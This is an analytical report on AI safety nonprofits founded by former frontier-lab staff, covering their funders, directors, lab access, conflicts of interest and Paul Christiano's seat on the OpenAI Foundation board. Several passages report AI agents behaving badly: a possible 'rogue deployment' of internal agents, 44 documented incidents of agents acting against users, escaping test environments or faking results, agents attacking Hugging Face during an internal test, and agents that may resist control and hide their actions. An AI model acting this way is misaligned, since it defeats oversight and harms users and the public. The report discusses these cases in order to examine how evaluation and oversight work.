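Coefficient Giving (including its grants as Open Philanthropy) and SFF gave at least $5 million of this funding. The actual amount is higher, because Coefficient Giving also gave unknown amounts to AVERI and Sampura. The amount would be highest if Coefficient Giving supplied almost half of AVERI's money and all of Sampura's.

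| | All five nonprofits | Without METR |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable money | $36.0 million | $18.3 million |
| Lowest share from the two grantmakers | 14% | 23% |
| Highest share from the two grantmakers | 42% | 79% |

METR greatly affects the two grantmakers' share of the money because of the Audacious grant. Without METR, that share could have been anywhere from less than a quarter to more than three-quarters.

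Undisclosed gifts could also change these figures. If they added another $10 million, including money from the AI Futures Project's individual donor, and none of it came from the two grantmakers, the range for all five nonprofits would fall to between 11% and 33%.

SFF's place in effective altruism is also debatable. It has its own method and a single wealthy donor, and it supports causes from biosecurity to longevity. But in 2025 it recommended $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was one of its recommenders in 2024. SFF is best treated as part of the wider circle that includes effective altruists and rationalists.

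AVERI is the only one of the six nonprofits known to have received funding from lab employees or businesses. It doesn't publish separate amounts for them, so their shares of the funding can't be calculated.

### Directors and senior staff

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has three directors: Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin. ARC also lists Christiano as its executive director and president, so he sits on the board that supervises him, but the other two directors can outvote him.

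Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, which is not in the table of nonprofits founded by former lab employees but has close links to two that are, ARC and METR. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR now lists him among its technical staff.

AVERI's board consists of Brundage, Max Henderson and Mike McCormick. McCormick founded Halcyon Futures, one of AVERI's donors. Young organisations commonly have a funder on the board, but the seat gives Halcyon more influence over how AVERI is run than donors without one have. AVERI and ARC have no directors in common.

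The people who run the AI Futures Project day to day came from other AI safety and effective altruist organisations. Lauren Mangla, its managing director, handled membership and events at Constellation, an AI safety research centre. Before that she ran SPAR, the mentoring programme that later paid for some of Jain's research. Nicole Sanna, the chief of staff, built operations systems for organisations including EA Funds, an effective altruist grantmaker.

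Through SFF, Tallinn has funded several organisations where their colleagues worked earlier, none of which was founded by people from frontier labs. In 2024 SFF recommended $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, which Larsen founded. In 2025 it recommended $170,000 for Sage, which Eli Lifland co-founded, and $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead had been fellows.

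Ajeya Cotra moved from Open Philanthropy to METR's technical staff. In December 2021, while still at Open Philanthropy, she wrote ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge with Christiano and Mark Xu. Open Philanthropy made its first recorded grant to ARC three months later. There is no evidence that she had a part in that decision, but the funder was already familiar with ARC's work.

METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its donors, so her later move was not clearly from a funder to its grantee. The two are connected less directly, because METR's team was still part of ARC when Open Philanthropy gave ARC its grants.

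### What shared funders and directors can prove

A shared funder is weak evidence that former lab employees form a distinct group. In 2024 ARC, METR and the AI Futures Project together received $906,000, less than 5% of the money SFF recommended in its main round. In 2025 METR and the AI Futures Project received 7.5%. SFF put about $29 million into AI that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Most of it went to organisations outside the table, including a responsible AI lab at Cornell and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank.

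The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is also an obvious place for any new AI safety nonprofit to apply. It distributed about $2 million in its first round in 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and about $35 million in 2025. Few donors in the field are this large, so unconnected founders could easily end up with the same one.

SFF's lists also contain only successful applicants, so they don't show whether having worked at a lab helps founders raise money. A donor who trusts people from OpenAI could make the same grants as one who funds most serious applicants. Telling the two apart would require comparing former lab employees with other applicants, including those SFF rejected.

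A shared director is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared small donor, because a board can dismiss a chief executive. But Christiano is the only person known to have sat on the boards of two of the six nonprofits, ARC and METR, and he joined METR's after it left ARC. He had helped create both, so his two seats are weak evidence of how founders from different labs or years met.

Christiano announced ARC 11 months before its first recorded grant from Open Philanthropy, so that grant did not pay for the launch. SFF gave the AI Futures Project $190,000 at about the time the organisation formed, before SFF made its 2024 decision. Coefficient Giving was involved with Sampura even earlier, while Jain was still deciding whether to found an organisation.

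## What does a lab career give a founder, and does it compromise the nonprofit?

Future founders who work at a frontier lab learn how companies make safety decisions and meet people who can later arrange access to unreleased models. They can also gain a public reputation and some money. People who never worked at a lab have obtained most of these things too. But former lab employees face a suspicion that other founders mostly avoid, because they may judge companies where they have friends, once owned shares or, in Paul Christiano's case, have a seat on the parent organization's board.

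### Knowledge of how labs work

Miles Brundage's case for audits draws on his time at OpenAI, where he learned that companies were working out for themselves how to use outside testers. They "kind of write their own rules", he told Fortune in remarks that The Decoder also published. An outsider could have guessed this from the companies' published policies, but Brundage's teams had started OpenAI's external testing, so he would also have known which steps the company could skip without anyone outside noticing.

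At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments with human participants and learned that people often badly misunderstood what she was asking them, as she told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. METR's tasks can also give misleading results. A research engineer from Anthropic who tried one spent the whole time on an ambitious method that didn't work, and scored zero. Anyone who took that score at face value would have concluded that the task was too hard for a skilled engineer.

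Barnes could have learned this lesson without working at a lab, because she had met the same problem in a survey project with people from AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field. She also told Filan she hadn't seen much evidence of really good tests hidden inside the labs. If she was right, former employees take away few secret testing methods, and their knowledge of how companies make decisions is more valuable.

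Knowledge from a lab job goes out of date. Christiano left OpenAI, then a much smaller company, almost two years before it released ChatGPT. Former employees also can't publish confidential information, so what they learned mostly helps them choose what to work on.

### Contacts and access to models

Christiano credited his connections at OpenAI and Anthropic with making it easier for ARC to test their models. A founder can also get this kind of access without having worked at a frontier lab. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, came from academic research and forecasting. Apollo launched in May 2023, and by September 2024 it had tested OpenAI's o1 before release for signs that the model would secretly pursue its own goals.

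Apollo therefore took at most 16 months to get access to an important unreleased model. Barnes joined ARC in 2022, and her team tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, so she was probably somewhat faster. Apollo also came later, when labs were more used to outside testers, partly because of ARC's work. And by mid-2024 its head of governance was Charlotte Stix, whom *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists among OpenAI's former staff. Apollo is good evidence that a founder doesn't need a lab career, but weaker evidence that an organisation can do without any lab contacts.

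Between March and June 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Barnes, METR's founder, has no known past job at Anthropic or Meta. Friendships may have helped her team get its first invitation, but by 2026 its track record probably mattered more.

### Reputation and money

Journalists and legislators value former employees as witnesses because they can give firsthand accounts of a lab that outsiders can't. Daniel Kokotajlo could describe what he had seen at OpenAI, and he was more believable because he had been prepared to give up most of his family's wealth to speak freely.

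Legislators also want experts, who can come from outside the labs. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named three people due to brief senators in September 2026. One was Ajeya Cotra, who came to METR from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The others were Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work at Google, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Cotra had just spent a few days in OpenAI's offices helping to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, which may have been as useful to her audience as years on the staff.

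There is little evidence that lab shares paid for any of the six nonprofits. In the discussion under *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a METR researcher, evidently Barnes, wrote that in September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. She didn't say who would receive it. Another former employee, apparently Geoffrey Irving, wrote that he had left OpenAI too early to have any vested equity. When Kokotajlo resigned, he expected to lose his equity.

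A lab salary could still help a founder save enough to live on for a few months. Rishub Jain paid for some of his computing himself before Sampura had a grant. But donors can cover the same early costs for people without savings, and several of these organisations had donors within about a year of starting. High pay at the labs also makes hiring harder for a nonprofit once it is running. METR, for example, has to compete with the labs for researchers.

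### Disagreement as a reason to leave

Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson's *Disagreements and Intra-Industry Spinoffs* (2010) argues that many employees who leave a company to found another in the same industry do so because they disagree with management about what the company should do. An employee who can't persuade the managers to pursue an idea will leave once the expected gain from pursuing it alone exceeds the cost of starting a firm.

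Suppose an idea would cost $2 million to try and would be worth $10 million if it worked. Managers who give it a 10% chance expect a return of $1 million, so they turn it down. An employee who shares their goals but gives it a 40% chance expects $4 million and has a good reason to leave.

For AI safety nonprofits, this theory predicts that founders will have argued for something inside the lab, lost, and then pursued it outside. It also predicts more departures after a change of leadership or policy that makes persuasion look hopeless. Jain fits the theory best, since he founded Sampura to pursue an approach his colleagues doubted, though the known disagreement was more with other researchers than with DeepMind's managers.

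Kokotajlo fits the theory only partly. He had failed to persuade Sam Altman to put safety first, but he left to publish forecasts, not to build the safer OpenAI he had argued for. For that he needed independence from an employer more than a change in its policy. Christiano wanted to return to theoretical work and didn't describe any quarrel.

The theory fits Brundage least well. OpenAI could have accepted his audit proposal in full and still been unable to carry it out, because a company can't be its own independent auditor. An engineer with an idea for a better car has no such reason to leave if the managers agree to build it.

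Joe Benton's reasons for leaving Anthropic show another difference. In Klepper and Thompson's theory, a dissatisfied employee might start a better-run rival. But Benton blames competition, which would put the same pressure on any rival he started. So he joined METR and called for stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and for independent checks on whether companies meet minimum safety standards.

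An evaluator needs permission from its founder's old lab to evaluate it, at least until the law gives outsiders a right of access, whereas a new car company can compete with its founder's old employer without permission.

### Examining companies that can refuse

METR's early trial evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others were informal. Some of these labs gave it non-public access and free computing, but it had no formal commitment that this would continue. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR explaining this and saying that outside evaluators should have such commitments.

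Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and free tokens, the units of text in which companies measure model use, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which could pay for a great deal of ordinary model use. But METR could not buy access to an internal model that a company did not want to share.

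The companies also need to trust METR with their secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to the model by a codename. A serious leak would give every lab a reason to deny METR access. In 2026 attackers stole a key METR used for publicly available models, though METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

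Secrecy prevents readers of METR's work from checking some of its evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR made public, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This gave them less power than approving METR's conclusions would have, but a company could still withhold the fact that would make a conclusion convincing.

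METR found that AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. An evaluator concerned only with protecting its access would probably not have published this. But METR's summary presented the finding as one about AI companies as a group, which is easier for any one of them to accept than a verdict on its own models.

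After the attack on Hugging Face, two outside experts, Arnold and Llerena, objected that the investigation depended too much on OpenAI's goodwill. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and they suggest that it work with experts like METR. They therefore object to the investigators' lack of legal power, but seem to regard them as competent.

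METR wants much of the same access. By July 2026 it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. METR asked companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. Companies can still refuse a public request like this, though it is harder to ignore quietly than a private one.

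A lab can also put pressure on critics without refusing anything outright. In the comment that was evidently hers, Barnes wrote that labs might become less keen to collaborate with a critic, enforce confidentiality more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. She wrote that confidentiality agreements and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts also discourage criticism. She thought these two and the labs' possible reactions mattered most, although the non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving OpenAI probably had some effect too.

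Most of these pressures would also affect Apollo's staff. Former lab employees have more reason to be cautious because they are more likely to have friends at the company and to know things they have promised to keep secret.

### Fees, gifts and shares

METR, AVERI and Apollo have chosen different ways to limit their dependence on the labs.

| | METR | AVERI | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from labs | None for risk assessments | Doesn't carry out audits | Market-rate fees, never tied to the result |
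| Free model use | Accepts it | Several companies have offered it | Not known |
| Gifts from lab employees | Refuses them | Accepts them from staff below executive level | Not known |
| Staff with a financial interest | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Not known | Excludes them from that evaluation |

Apollo charges for its work because it wants evaluation to develop like established industries, where specialists earn a fair price. It also promises in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) not to take other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This keeps a company from rewarding a favourable report with a donation. But Apollo could still lose income if a client takes its next model to another evaluator. METR has no fees to lose, but a company it offends can just as easily end METR's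 access to its models.

METR's rule on gifts used to be much looser. In 2025 METR accepted donations from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. On a budget of $20 million, that would have allowed almost $10 million from people whose employers METR was assessing. If most of that money had come from one lab's employees, METR could have lost a large share of its funding by angering them.

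METR now refuses donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which closes that route. The phrase "at the direction of" should also cover an employee who steers money through a separate fund. Former employees can still give.

Brundage treats gifts from lab employees as a sign of support for accountability. He told Fortune that AVERI's donors included "people who know where the bodies are buried". His reading is fair, since an employee who wanted weak oversight would have little reason to fund a campaign for audits. But the same people may own shares whose value depends on how strict the audits are. AVERI can have a looser rule on such gifts than METR because it issues no verdict on any company's models. The risk is greatest in its work on standards, where a small change of wording could suit every lab.

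Founders who keep shares in their former lab can still have a conflict of interest after they leave. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but former employees had only occasional chances to sell, and OpenAI didn't allow her to donate the shares or pass them to another employee. She may still have owned them when her team tested GPT-4.

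Her pledge would have reduced the conflict of interest, because she would have kept only $20 of every $100 the shares were worth. The team's reassuring conclusion about GPT-4 was convenient for OpenAI, but it was no more favorable than the team's conclusion about Anthropic's model, and nothing suggests that the shares influenced it. Apollo's rule would have avoided the question by keeping anyone with a financial interest out of the test.

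### Christiano's seat on the OpenAI Foundation board

None of these rules covers a person who works for a nonprofit, a lab's parent and the government at the same time. Christiano has done so since September 2026, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He also leads ARC and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He sits on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security throughout OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

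Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both the charity and the company, but he is only an observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government job he would take no part in any matter involving OpenAI or in any evaluation of AI models.

The second restriction matters because CAISI also tests models from OpenAI's competitors. Without it, a director of OpenAI's parent could have judged a rival's unreleased model or learned its secrets. But evaluating frontier models was a large part of Christiano's government work, so the recusal also deprives CAISI of his help with the work he knows best.

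凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes outside concern about his two roles and says the US government had not formally responded. It also calls him the head of CAISI, which would make the conflict much worse, but the Foundation describes him as a senior adviser there.

The Foundation announced no similar rule for ARC. The need is less obvious, since ARC studies the theory of neural networks and doesn't assess OpenAI's products. A conflict could still arise if OpenAI wanted to fund ARC or adopt its methods, or if ARC's researchers wanted to criticise OpenAI. Christiano, who helps to oversee OpenAI, also answers to Buck Shlegeris, one of ARC's directors. Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, whose staff have investigated OpenAI and tested its monitoring. Both men have reason to want strict inspections, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether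 their relationship had made one more lenient.

The argument for taking the seat depends on the committee's power. In the LessWrong discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, one reader quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Another reader explained that the Foundation owns only about 26% of the company but can appoint and replace all of its directors.

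These powers are substantial on paper. A committee that holds them needs someone who can recognise a weak argument for safety, and few people are better qualified than Christiano. He has said that he owns no OpenAI equity, so he has no shares to protect if he votes to delay a release.

The powers may still apply too late. A sceptical reader pointed out that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, before release. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's internal tests. The agreement's reference to safety measures might cover training and internal use, but its clearest example is stopping a release. Judging by the same discussion, the Foundation's board is also not very separate from the business. Nine people, including Altman, sat on both boards, and only Kolter and Christiano sat on the Foundation's alone.

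Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks companies might fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. Automated researchers could then improve the methods used to build their successors, and within six months this might produce more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. Meanwhile, companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to resist human control and hide what they have done.

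He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Taken together, the two numbers imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the world gets through the first year, the risk over the following two is

1 − 0.85 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 11.5%,

or about 6% a year. He described the figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. They help explain why he would take a part-time seat despite the conflicts. If the danger is that close, an existing committee with power over a leading lab may be more useful than an independent body that would take years to acquire any. He also thinks a single developer can do a lot without waiting for its rivals, by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk.

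Christiano's harshest critic on LessWrong, also formerly affiliated with OpenAI, thought this kind of reasoning had already done great damage. He believed that AGI companies had captured much of the AI safety field, and that ties to OpenAI had led researchers, including Christiano and himself, to "behave in low-integrity ways". He thought safety researchers first had to be willing to speak honestly about the companies, and he saw the appointment as a commitment not to do so. He gave up his membership of Constellation, the AI safety research centre, because he considered Christiano the biggest influence on its strategy.

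The charge of capture is hard to test, because a director may stay quiet in public whether they have persuaded the company to change or the company has won them over. There is already some evidence that the seat affects what Christiano says. One reader who defended him acknowledged that Christiano had softened his statement because he was now a director. Another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing. Both could be right if he has become more worried and also more careful.

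A different defence accepts that ARC's executive director will lose some of his public voice, but holds that some thoughtful people should join powerful institutions and argue from within while others stay outside and say what they think. That division of labour is sensible for the field, but it doesn't help ARC, whose director is now doing both jobs. The same dual role would be a much more serious problem for METR, because people rely on METR's word about what companies' models can do, while mathematicians can check ARC's proofs whatever they think of its director.

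Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, and wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. One commenter, who considers technical work for OpenAI unethical, still found Christiano's role defensible because he trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if that changed. Readers then asked why Christiano had never publicly mentioned the non-disparagement agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. The commenter found Christiano's reply reasonable, but a director's duty of confidentiality could also limit how much Christiano could explain if he resigned.
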